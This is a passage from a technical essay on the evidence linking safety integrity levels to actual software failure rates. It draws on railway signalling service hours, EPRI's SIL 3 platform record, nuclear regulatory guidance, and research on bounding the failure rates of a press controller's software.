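| LockTrac L90 interlockings | 20,000 signals by 2014, at an assumed 50 per interlocking | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016, the first in 1989 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
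| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

He assumed that each fleet grew at a steady rate up to the date of his source and then stopped. For SSI, this gives an average of 375 interlockings over the first 22 years and 750 over the next 12, or 17,250 years of service in total. He reduced the ERTMS hours from 900 million because trains don't run all day and the published figures cover vehicles under contract, some of which may not yet have been in use.

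Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling, and he reasons that the public would have heard of one. Setting F to zero would imply that no accident can ever happen, so he assumed one:

1 / (7.1 × 10⁸) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour

Short describes this 1/NT rule as a conservative upper bound, but it is less cautious than the zero-failure formula, 3/NT. If the true accident rate were 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the five fleets would have had a 37% chance of an accident-free record, so the rule gives a limit with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

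SSI, the oldest equipment in the table, predates the methods that Short wanted to test. It entered service in 1985, two years before HSE's guidelines and long before the railway standards. Short includes it because the standards "merely codified" existing good practice, and some of the engineers who designed the early interlockings later helped write the standards. That is a fair reason to count SSI as evidence for careful signalling engineering, but it is weaker evidence for the SIL 4 technique tables, which nobody could have followed in 1985.

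### From accidents to unsafe failures

The SIL 4 band limits unsafe failures, and most unsafe failures hurt nobody. If a signal wrongly shows green when no train is near, the failure may go unnoticed. Suppliers and railways keep records of failures but seldom publish them. The European Union Agency for Railways reported an average of just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, without separating electronic equipment from older types.

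Short therefore estimated the ratio of unsafe failures to accidents from a different kind of event, trains passing red signals. In Britain, trains did this in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year between 1992 and 2001, and four accidents resulted, or about one for every 500 events. To allow for differences between railways, he assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. He rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour and multiplied it by this range to get 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour.

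This range is the SIL 2 band, which Short expected his readers to find an anticlimax. Because no accidents occurred in the hours he counted, the calculation gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, and it does not show that SIL 4 signalling fails as often as SIL 2 allows. With ten times as many accident-free hours, the limit for the same equipment would have been ten times lower. At 95% confidence, the range rises to between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, which extends into the SIL 1 band.

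The ratio is also uncertain. With only four accidents, the true British figure could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 200 to 1,800 events per accident. Short argues that the same circumstances, such as the absence of another train or a driver who sees the danger in time, usually prevent a collision whether a driver passes a red signal or a signal falsely shows green. But a driver who passes a red signal may realise the mistake and brake, whereas a driver who sees a false green has no reason to. If false greens lead to accidents more often, the ratio and Short's failure rate are both too high. They could instead be too low, because a faulty signal can show green for hours with no train approaching.

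Counting unsafe failures directly would avoid the ratio. At the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, about seven unsafe failures would be expected in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours. Short knew of "two or three" from first-hand accounts. The count is uncertain because one occurred in testing, before the system entered service, and may not count. If these were the only failures and all occurred in the five fleets, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for two failures, just inside the SIL 4 band, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for three, just outside it. But one retired engineer is unlikely to have heard of every failure in five fleets over more than thirty years, so the true number could easily be well above seven.

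### The missing fleets

Short's total leaves out most of the equipment he believes is in service. Europe has perhaps a dozen or more types of electronic interlocking, and he had figures for four. He found none for axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels in and out of a section of track, or for ERTMS radio centres. An SSI interlocking can also control up to 63 trackside modules, each a programmable safety device. Metros would add thousands more on-board units.

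He then estimated what fuller data might show. He doubled the interlocking hours and assumed 25 remote modules and 25 axle counters for every interlocking. With 500 unsafe failures for his one assumed accident, the result is

500 / (4.2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour

Short rounds this to 10⁻⁸, the boundary of the SIL 4 band, and calls it a conjecture that needs more data. The five fleets in his table account for less than 2% of the hours in this sum. The conjecture also assumes that none of the extra equipment has caused an accident. It still uses 1/NT, and multiplying by 3 for 95% confidence would raise the limit to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, in the SIL 3 band.

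Including small devices in the count also changes what the rate refers to. The safety function here is a correct green light, which may depend on an axle counter, an interlocking and a trackside module all working. If each fails unsafely at 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the function fails unsafely at about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Counting the three devices separately triples the equipment-hours without making the signal any safer.

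Short concluded that the published data were not sufficient to settle the matter, and he hoped his paper would provoke people into supplying more. His accident figure is still useful as an overall check. Signalling engineers' best practice has produced equipment with a very good safety record, although nobody can say how much of that record is due to the software, the hardware, or the drivers and rules that prevent a failure from becoming a collision.

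### The 1.6 billion hours of SIL 3 platforms

The largest published total comes from the American nuclear industry, which wanted to use equipment that other industries had already tried. Its research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reviewed failure data for nine platforms with SIL 3 certification. A platform is the hardware and basic software of a programmable controller, on which each customer runs its own application program. The basic software of these nine platforms had a systematic capability of SC 3.

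The review is EPRI report 3002011817, *Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Certification Efficacy for Nuclear Power*. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes its findings in the draft NEI 20-07, *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021). According to the draft, the platforms had run for more than 1.6 billion hours after certification, and the researchers found no common cause failure due to software. *Risk Informed Design*, an EPRI presentation (Gibson, 2022), gives over 2 billion hours for the same report, again with no such failure at platform level.

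The zero-failure formula, applied to 1.6 billion hours, gives a failure rate below 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, more than 50 times lower than the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷. The record would still support that limit if investigators had recognised only 2% of the common cause failures that occurred.

But that rate covers only common cause failures, so it leaves out other dangerous software failures, such as a fault that stops a single controller. NEI quotes EPRI as finding that some products failed more often in the field than predicted because of systematic failures, which typically came from manufacturing problems and never from software faults. This finding covers only those products, so the other platforms may have had software failures.

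It is also hard to reconcile with the same draft's statement that EPRI's results are "conclusive" and demonstrate that certified equipment achieves its SIL reliability targets. Both statements could be true if the predicted rates were well below the targets, as the manufacturer's calculated 4 × 10⁻⁸ is below the SIL 3 limit. But a buyer who relied on a predicted rate would still have been wrong about some of these products.

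The pooled figure also hides differences between platforms. If the nine platforms had equal shares of the hours, each would have about 178 million, which supports a rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The record of a platform with only 10 million hours would support a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is not enough for SIL 3.

### How would anyone have known?

NEI wanted to use the record to change how the industry deals with common cause failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plants to consider whether one software fault could disable several redundant safety channels. A plant can rule this out by using diverse equipment or, for simple devices, by very extensive testing. NEI proposed letting plants rule it out in a third way, by choosing a platform certified to SIL 3 and SC 3, using it within the limits of its certificate, and writing the application software to objectives drawn from IEC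 61508. A plant that did this could stop treating the platform's software as a possible source of common cause failure, but would still have to analyse other sources, such as data links.

NRC staff asked whether EPRI's report contained evidence that there had been no common cause failures, on what basis a certifier or investigator had decided this for each set of failures, and why the method would have identified one had it occurred. NEI replied that it had revised the relevant section to give a "holistic technical justification" (NEI, 2021).

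The revised section repeats EPRI's conclusion and adds an argument that certification is rigorous. For example, many products fail their first assessment, and the most common remedy is better diagnostics, which put the equipment into a safe state when they detect a failure. This is good evidence that certification changes products, but the section doesn't describe how an investigator would have distinguished software failures from others. The calculation above holds even if the method recognised only one common cause failure in 50, but not if it could not recognise them at all.

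Many safety controllers also act only on demand, so a fault in their shutdown code may cause no visible trouble for years. If each controller in EPRI's review had one real demand a year, the 1.6 billion hours would include about 183,000 demands. That is still a lot of evidence, if operators noticed every failed shutdown and someone found the cause.

Nuclear Automation Engineering, a company that commented on an earlier draft of NEI 20-07, offered another explanation for the clean record. Process plants use the same platform in many different applications and with less redundancy than a reactor. The same fault may therefore exist in every copy but be triggered in only one plant at a time. A reactor's redundant channels receive nearly the same readings, so the conditions that trigger a fault would occur in all of them together.

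The company's other examples concern hidden failures. A software fault might wrongly close a valve on a standby pump, and nobody would know until the next periodic test. If the same thing happened to a second pump some months later, neither pump would work in an emergency. In the company's view, engineers can learn from operating history only that past applications have not triggered the hidden defects.

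In the slides for his railway talk, Short treats the variety of applications as an advantage. He answers the objection that 1,000 units with the same software are evidence about only one program by noting that it runs in 1,000 different situations. Variety does give a fault more chances to appear. If EPRI's investigators had reliable information on causes, it would have included the single failures, and the absence of software failures would count in the platforms' favour. But single failures would not show how redundant channels behave when they all meet the same trigger, which was the NRC staff's concern.

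NEI also extends its conclusion from platforms to application software, reasoning that developers would use the same techniques for both. EPRI's record does not cover this step. The manufacturer of the press controller could cite such a record for a certified operating system it had bought, but not for the code that controls when the press may start.

### What became of NEI 20-07

NEI later changed its approach and sent NRC a new version for review in July 2023. *Request for Review of Nuclear Energy Institute Draft Technical Report NEI 20-07* (Campbell, 2023) describes guidance built on EPRI's tools for analysing hazards and finding credible sources of common cause failure. The letter does not mention the 1.6 billion hours, and it asks NRC to withhold most of the document from the public.

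In March 2024, NRC released a request from NEI (2024) to return that version and replace it. NRC staff discussed their questions and feedback with NEI in April. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2024) lists another meeting on 30 July, at which NEI planned to describe changes to the draft. NRC called this a "presubmittal" meeting, so the revised guidance was then still a draft that NRC had not endorsed.

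NEI has also proposed a more modest use of certificates in separate guidance, NEI 17-06, which was considered by ACRS, a committee that advises NRC. Under this guidance, SIL certification helps a plant justify accepting commercial digital equipment. The certificate only has to support the case for the product's quality, not show that common cause failure needs no further thought.

### Aircraft software and nuclear instruments

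Short found few other studies that estimate failure rates from service. He cites a 1996 paper by Shooman, *Avionics Software Problem Occurrence Rates*, which analysed databases from the US aviation authority. By Short's account, its evidence suggested fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. That would meet the SIL 3 limit, but that ceiling is 100 times the 10⁻⁹ rate Butler and Finelli discussed for life-critical systems. Any such estimate also depends on how many software problems crews and airlines reported.

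A recent US project shows how much information a service record must contain to be useful. The NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether existing records could yield failure rates for the digital equipment in US nuclear plants. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports the results from two databases. One holds the reports that plants must send to the NRC about safety-significant events, and the other is an industry system that also covers routine problems.

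| | Reports to NRC, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records searched | 1,580 | 2,104 in a broad instrumentation category |
| Digital equipment events | 43 | 636 |
| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |

(In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software.)

Failure rates could not be calculated from either database because the records don't consistently include how many devices were in service, how long they had run or how many demands they had met. The share of reports to the NRC that involved digital equipment rose from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023, but plants may have been installing more of it.

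The industry database is also missing causes for 433 of the 489 hardware events and 109 of the 178 software events. The most common failed component was the processor, and one of its typical failures was a "lockup", or temporary freeze, which software can also cause. If a technician restarts a frozen controller and it works again, the event may be recorded as a processor failure of unknown cause, even if software caused the freeze. In the reports to NRC, which usually describe causes in more detail, software was involved in 47% of the events, compared with 28% in the industry database. Better investigation may explain part of this difference, but the more serious events may also be more likely to involve software.

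Nuclear plants are among the most closely supervised users of digital equipment. If even their records so often fail to give the cause of a failure, NRC's staff had good reason to ask how well process plants and their suppliers had identified the causes of the failures behind EPRI's figure.

An earlier review by Brookhaven National Laboratory found events of the kind missing from EPRI's record. According to NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, Brookhaven identified 97 digital failures in reports from 2005 to 2016, and 18 of them were potential or confirmed common cause failures. Some did not involve software. At Palo Verde 2 in 2005, for example, a hardware failure in a protection computer could have affected several redundant channels. The count doesn't contradict EPRI's finding about software, but it supports Nuclear Automation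 Engineering's point that redundant channels in a reactor can share causes of failure.

### What rates the records support

The table applies the 95% zero-failure limit to each record that has both hours and a count. For unsafe signalling failures, it combines that limit with Short's ratio.

| Record | Hours | Events counted | What could have been missed | Rate supported, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
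| SIL 4 signalling, accidents (Short) | 7.1 × 10⁸ | 0 | Very little, since accidents are public | Below 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| SIL 4 signalling, unsafe failures (Short) | 7.1 × 10⁸ | No count, only a ratio to accidents | Almost any failure that hurt nobody | Below 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the ratio |
| SIL 3 platforms, software common cause failures (EPRI, as reported by NEI) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 0 | Failures that nobody traced to software, and faults that redundant channels never met together | Below 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, averaged over nine platforms |
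| Critical avionics software (Shooman, as reported by Short) | – | Problems in aviation databases | Problems that nobody reported | Below 10⁻⁷, as a suggestion |
| Digital equipment in US nuclear plants (Liu and colleagues) | Not recorded | 43 and 636 | Events that the search terms missed, and most causes | None |

None of these records compares one level with another. Short deliberately included only SIL 4 equipment, EPRI reviewed only SIL 3 platforms, and the Idaho researchers did not sort their events by level. The signalling and platform figures come from dividing different events by different hours, and this alone makes SIL 3 products appear at least 200 times as reliable as SIL 4 products.

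Better failure reporting on railways would not fully solve this problem. Short points out that the railway software standard EN 50128 assigned one set of methods to SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another to SIL 3 and SIL 4. Even with a complete record of software developed under the standard, researchers could therefore compare only the lower pair of levels with the upper pair.

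## What an assessor may claim from a level

The person assessing the press controller can't wait for better service records. Someone building a risk model of the factory needs a dangerous failure rate for the controller, and the assessor has to supply a number or explain why there isn't one.

### Using the band as the failure rate

The easiest failure rate for an assessor to claim for a SIL 3 controller is 10⁻⁷ per hour, taken from its level. In *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, a report for the NRC, Azarm and Khericha (2020) found that civil aviation, the chemical industry and railways rely on SILs, while NASA does not. They also found that analysts enter reliability data for SIL-certified equipment directly into risk models, although the technical basis for the figures in IEC 61508 is "not known" and the supporting data are not public.

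According to a summary of the EPRI studies, they apply a SIL failure-rate band even to software that was not developed to IEC 61508. One conclusion is that nuclear plants' own development process is at least as good as SIL 4, so analysts could use the SIL 4 failure rates. But EPRI's reports also give two different failure probabilities, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Azarm and Khericha's account of aviation seems too broad, at least for aircraft software. In 2022, consultants surveyed practice for ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Aviation engineers said in the survey that they leave software failure rates out of their final risk figures. This is consistent with DO-178C, which by design provides no such rates.

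Leaving software out of a model amounts to assuming it never fails, so even a doubtful number may be better than none. But a wrong number can misdirect spending. Suppose the model assumes 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the guard sensor and 10⁻⁷ for the controller. The controller then appears to cause a sixth of the failures, so the factory buys better sensors. If the controller's software really fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the controller causes 95% of the failures and the new sensors hardly help.

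The analyst can check whether uncertainty about the controller's failure rate matters by running the model with rates of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. If the factory would choose the same protection in all three cases, it can decide without knowing the rate. Otherwise, the SIL band is too weak a basis for the choice. Aviation engineers similarly use round powers of ten to work out how reliable software needs to be.

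### Capping the claim

British nuclear inspectors use limits instead. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives 10⁻⁴ failures per demand as the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the limit is about 0.3. The guide also links claims to the techniques in IEC 61508. The values below are per demand, or per year for continuous functions.

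| Safety class | Techniques ONR initially expects | Claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim if the system meets the assessment criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The manufacturer's claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is slightly lower than a class 2 system may claim. ONR would initially expect SIL 4 techniques for that claim in a nuclear plant, so the SIL 3 dossier would fall short of that expectation regardless of what an examination of the product showed.

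Good development is half of the case that ONR wants. For the other half, people independent of the supplier must examine the finished software, preferably with different methods. If they find many faults, the operator has to correct them and re-examine the whole development process for similar mistakes.

For functions that act on demand, ONR recommends supporting the claimed probability of failure with statistical testing. A claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests. Risk models usually use best estimates, at 50% confidence, which need only about 7,000 tests for the same probability. The same 46,000 tests therefore support a best estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and copying that figure from a risk model into a safety claim makes the system look almost seven times better without any more testing. The consultants also found that using cautious software figures in a model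 full of best estimates can artificially make software dominate the results.

A cap stops developers from claiming ever lower failure rates by producing more paperwork. It also makes designers look for risk reduction elsewhere. Where a plant needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, ONR normally expects a second, simple system built from hardware. ONR also warns inspectors about combining small claims for several systems. Multiplying the failure probabilities of three unproven systems at 0.3 each gives 0.027, but ONR wants the combined claim to be no better than about 0.1.

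The limits are still judgements rather than measurements. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to fixed limits applies here, since a simple interlock that has passed billions of realistic simulated cycles may justify a stronger claim than a complex control system. The limits also restrict only what an assessor may claim, so a system built with SIL 4 techniques could still fail more often than once in 10,000 demands.

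### Claiming only that the team followed the practice

The assessor could also decline to give a number and confirm only that the team followed the SIL 3 requirements. An auditor can check that statement, and it doesn't depend on any disputed link between techniques and failure rates.

A statement that software was developed as its level requires doesn't give the person building the risk model a failure rate for the controller. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety: relating software assurance and software integrity*, call such a statement "of little relevance" to the safety of the overall system. That is a little harsh, because careful development is a good reason to trust test results. But a customer who receives only this statement may well enter 10⁻⁷ as the failure rate anyway.

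Nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries ask for more than an integrity level. Their report, *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), requires evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. If the system has a reliability target, developers must state the reliability the software has to achieve, though the report calls this "less demonstrable than other requirements".

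### Arguing from specific dangerous failures

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly see a "large inductive gap" between following a process and achieving a failure rate. They propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product, starting from the failures that could hurt someone.

One example is an air-to-air missile whose software must not cause a premature launch. The designers use two different software components for the launch interlock, which can lower the failure rate directly if the components are different enough not to fail together. Engineers then test each component and analyse its possible states to show that it is free of the hazardous failures they identified. Process evidence supports the tests by showing whether the testers were independent of the designers, tested every safety requirement, and ran the tests on the final code and the real hardware.

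For the press controller, the argument might begin like this:

| Dangerous failure | Evidence about the product | Why an assessor should trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The press starts with the guard open | Proof that every start command requires a closed guard | An independent engineer reviewed the postcondition and the proof's assumptions |
| The press keeps moving when the guard opens mid-stroke | Tests that open the guard at many points in the stroke | The testers used the released version on the real controller |
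| The press restarts by itself after a power cut | Tests that cut the power in each state of the program | A reviewer checked the list of states against the code |

An assessor can challenge each row or point out a dangerous failure that is missing. A list of completed techniques doesn't allow this, because nobody could tell from it that the team had never thought about power cuts, for example.

The weakness is in the last step. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly accept that they can't give a precise failure rate for each component, so their argument changes from how often the software fails to how confident people are that it works. They require this confidence to be "commensurate" with the target rate, but they give no way to convert one into the other. Two assessors could agree that the evidence in the table is strong and still disagree about whether it supports 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷. Habli, Hawkins and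 Kelly concede that a software engineer can rarely confirm that the software meets the required rate.

This is still the best basis for a claim about the press, because it concerns the failures that matter and shows where the evidence is thin. If the risk model needs a number, the assessor should calculate it separately from stated inputs.

### A number for the SIL 3 dossier

Suppose that the controller's 20 KLOC contain 0.5 faults per KLOC when the developers release the software for final testing. As in Bishop's SIL 1 project, 3% of the faults are dangerous. The team then runs 10,000 hours of representative tests and corrects any fault that causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, N/(eT), gives

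dangerous faults: N = 20 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.3

bound: 0.3 / (2.718 × 10,000) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is about 110 times the SIL 3 limit and slightly above even the SIL 1 limit. The next table changes one input at a time, and its last column shows how far that input alone would have to change for the bound to reach 10⁻⁷.

| Input | Assumed | Favourable value and bound | Unfavourable value and bound | Needed for 10⁻⁷ |
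| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code size | 20 KLOC | 5 KLOC: 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 KLOC: 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 180 lines |
| Faults per KLOC | 0.5 | 0.04: 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3: 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0045 |
| Share of faults that are dangerous | 3% | 1%: 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10%: 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.027% |
| Hours of testing or use | 10,000 | 1 million: 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,060: 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 million |

The densities come from Praxis's figure for MULTOS CA and Bishop's estimate for good commercial practice. The 1% is the share of anomalies that German reported as having safety implications, and 1,060 hours is the length of the final test in Bishop's project. The code sizes, the 10% and the million hours are only illustrations.

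Doubling the size, fault density or dangerous share doubles the bound, and doubling the hours halves it. The importance of each input therefore depends on how far it can realistically vary. Fault density is the most uncertain, and the two values in the table differ by a factor of 75. But even Praxis's density combined with a dangerous share of 1% gives a bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is still too high.

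Operating time matters most for reaching the target because it is the easiest input to measure and the only one the manufacturer can realistically improve a hundredfold. A thousand controllers in use would collect 1.1 million hours in 46 days, but no single unit would have run for longer than that. If the program counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, the counter overflows after 49.7 days, so the 1.1 million hours would not include a single overflow.

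Hardware failures also count toward the target. If the hardware's calculated rate is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, only 6 × 10⁻⁸ is left for the software, before counting the sensor and the brake. The software would need 1.8 million hours.

So the bound neither supports nor refutes the manufacturer's claim. Such programs average 0.3 dangerous faults each, so at least 70% of them have none and never fail dangerously. A program with one dangerous fault could also meet the target if that fault caused failures as rarely as those in Adams's largest group, at about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour instead of the worst-case 10⁻⁴. The manufacturer may well be right about its controller, but it has not shown this, so the assessor's verdict should be "not demonstrated".

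### Signs of a bad claim

Some dossiers use a platform's certificate to cover the application. If the manufacturer bought a SIL 3 programmable controller and wrote its own program for the press, the certificate does not cover that program. ONR wants operators to assess separately whether a bought-in product suits its use. For claims as weak as 10⁻¹, but not stronger ones, it suggests that published information from an accredited test house may be enough to support the development side of the case. Adelard's *Research papers* include a method that justifies such controllers by their behaviour and considers the platform and the application separately.

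The result of a hardware calculation can also be mistaken for a figure that includes software. To check, the assessor can ask whether any number in the calculation would change if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". If none would, the result covers only the hardware. ONR also tells inspectors to reject any claim that a system's diagnostics detect 100% of faults.

A fault density also means little without a rule for which faults to count. The manufacturer's 0.5 faults per KLOC could be an estimate of all the faults in the program or a count of only those customers reported in three months. If customers had found only a fifth of the faults, the true density would be 2.5 per KLOC and the bound would be five times as high.

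A rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ is also suspicious. Measured rates rarely fall on the edge of a band, so someone probably copied the figure from the standard's table.

### Wording for a defensible claim

Suppose that the controller completed its 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure and that nobody changed the software during that time. The manufacturer could then replace "developed to SIL 3, so it fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours" with this:

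> The guard interlock requires SIL 3, which means fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the whole safety function. We developed version 2.1 of the application software with the techniques that IEC 61508-3 recommends for this level, except as listed in Appendix A. An independent organisation confirmed this but did not assess the software's failure rate. We calculate a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour from random failures of the controller's hardware, excluding software, the guard sensor and the brake. Appendix B lists the software failures that could let the press move with the guard open, with our proofs and tests for each and the assumptions behind them. Version 2.1 ran for 10,000 hours on the inputs described in Appendix C, while a separate monitor checked every output. We saw no dangerous failure. For presses with the same pattern of inputs, this supports a software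 failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95% confidence. If the software contained an average of 0.3 dangerous faults when the test began, as we estimate in Appendix D, its expected failure rate is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. We do not claim a lower rate for the software. Customers who need one should fit a protective device that does not depend on the software.

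## How to test whether levels predict outcomes

The manufacturer can claim so little for its SIL 3 software partly because nobody has measured whether SIL 3 software fails less often than SIL 2 software. In May 2014, researchers held a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne to discuss how to measure this. Graydon and Holloway, both researchers at NASA, organised the discussion and reported on it in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015).

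They describe relying on a standard as an experiment, because developers follow the standard, put the software into service and only then learn whether it is safe. Unless someone decides beforehand which data to collect, the experiment is unplanned and its results are unlikely to show whether the standard works. Daniels warns that, because nobody knows which requirements of DO-178B prevent accidents, people who want to cut costs could drop one that does.

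### What it means for a standard to work

Graydon and Holloway list four things people could mean when they say that a standard works. The examples apply them to the press controller.

| The standard works because it… | Example |
| --- | --- |
| limits the uncertainty in a claim about safety or correctness | Knowing that the team followed the SIL 3 requirements, an assessor can put a limit on the rate of dangerous failures |
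| deals with particular mistakes | Programmers type "or" instead of "and" less often, or reviewers catch it more often |
| promotes competence | Engineers learn good practice from the standard, or unskilled firms stay out of the market |
| gives certifiers leverage | The certifier withholds the certificate until the manufacturer adds a mechanical brake |

Only the first meaning would let a buyer infer a failure rate from a level, though levels can still save lives under the others. NEI's report that many products fail their first assessment suggests that certifiers have some influence.

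The text of a standard is the easiest thing to study, because anyone can buy a copy. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, wrote out the implied argument that a product is secure enough if it meets the Common Criteria, then looked for gaps. They found 121 problems, from vague wording to missing requirements for useful evidence. But studying the text can't show how people apply the standard. Critics of DO-178C, for example, complain that audits are subjective, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

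Several participants proposed tests of the conditions that must hold for a standard to work. Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, questioned whether assessors can judge conformity in practice. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, suggested trying to prove the theorem "if a software conforms to a standard, then it is correct". She hoped that stating the problem formally would clarify it, but did not claim that a proof was possible. Such studies can show that a condition does not hold, but they can't show that a standard works, because it may also depend on a condition nobody has thought of.

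### Asking how often software is free of faults

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that assessors of critical software don't expect to find faults, and would doubt the whole development process if they found any. The number of faults assessors remove therefore can't explain why higher levels require more work. DO-178C, for example, has 26 objectives for level D, 62 for C, 69 for B and 71 for A.

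Their answer is that the extra work makes people more confident that the software contains no fault capable of causing a failure of the severity in question. If p is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is the probability that faulty software fails on a demand, then

P(no failure in n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) shows why this helps. For an assessor to be 99% confident that a system will survive 100 demands, its pfd must be about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands about 10⁻⁶. But an assessor who is 99% confident that the software is fault-free can be at least that confident that it will survive any number of demands.

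The second term covers the case in which the software has faults, and the evidence for it comes from failure-free operation. Rushby and colleagues calculate that, for p above 0.9, even a worst-case prediction stays well above p if the system has already survived more than a tenth of the n demands. A thousand test flights could therefore support a prediction for nearly 10,000 flights in total. Completing those safely would support a prediction for nearly 100,000, and about five such steps lead from the test flights to 100 million. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" and contend that it explains how aviation certification works.

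The prediction depends on p, so they propose two ways to estimate it. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail from the kind of flaw those objectives address, or count the systems in service that have never had such a failure. If certifiers then accepted the theory, researchers would look for ways to base p on evidence.

Certifiers' answers would be opinions, as the SIL 4 failure rate originally was. Service records are better evidence, but about 300 systems without a fault would be needed to show, at 95% confidence, that p is above 0.99, and a system that has never failed may still contain a fault. The two methods would be more useful together. Before seeing the records, certifiers could predict how many level A and level C systems have failed. If they predicted a large difference and the records showed none, their extra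 confidence in level A would look unjustified.

### Counting the doubts that remain

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thinks we can't feasibly show a correlation between standards and accidents. He would judge a standard by how much uncertainty it removes, both about the requirements, such as how a sensor behaves in bad weather, and about whether the program meets them.

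He sets out the case for the software as a claim, the evidence for it, a reason why the evidence supports the claim, and the doubts that remain. For the press controller, part of it could be:

- **Claim:** The program never starts the press with the guard open.
- **Evidence:** It passed tests of every safety requirement, with 100% MC/DC.
- **Reason:** The tests show that the requirements hold whichever path the program takes.
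- **Doubt:** A run-time error, such as an overflow, could corrupt a value the tests did not use.

A standard can reduce this doubt by requiring a review against coding rules or an analysis with a tool such as SPARK's. McDermid thinks the tool is arguably better, but each method leaves a smaller doubt about whether the reviewer is competent or the tool is sound.

If an analyst does this for every level of a standard, less doubt should remain at each higher level. McDermid calls this an "uncertainty gradient". He proposes that experts first check for it on paper, followed by an experiment, perhaps with students, and then a study of companies' records. He suspects that some standards would fail this test, and cites the railway standard EN 50128. Its gradient would be flat between SIL 1 and 2 and between SIL 3 and 4, because the levels in each pair share the same methods.

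The paper check takes little work and could expose a badly designed set of levels before anyone collects field data. But it can only rank the levels, not show how much their failure rates differ, because the doubts that SIL 3 removes may concern faults that would hardly ever cause a failure.

### What researchers have done since

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of dangerous failure rates across SILs or DO-178C levels. Most later work develops the theory. Zhao and colleagues (2018) show how failure-free records of earlier, similar products can raise confidence that the next product from the same process is fault-free. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply the bootstrapping idea to the gradual introduction of a new type of system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical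 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that, under stated assumptions, let evidence from before a software change count after it.

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, used estimates from experts to build a statistical model that predicts the number of remaining defects from the quality of development, and the failure probability from the number of defects. *Application of a bayesian belief network model to reliability assessment* reports a later use of the model on a prototype reactor protection system, but a prototype has no long service record to check the result against.

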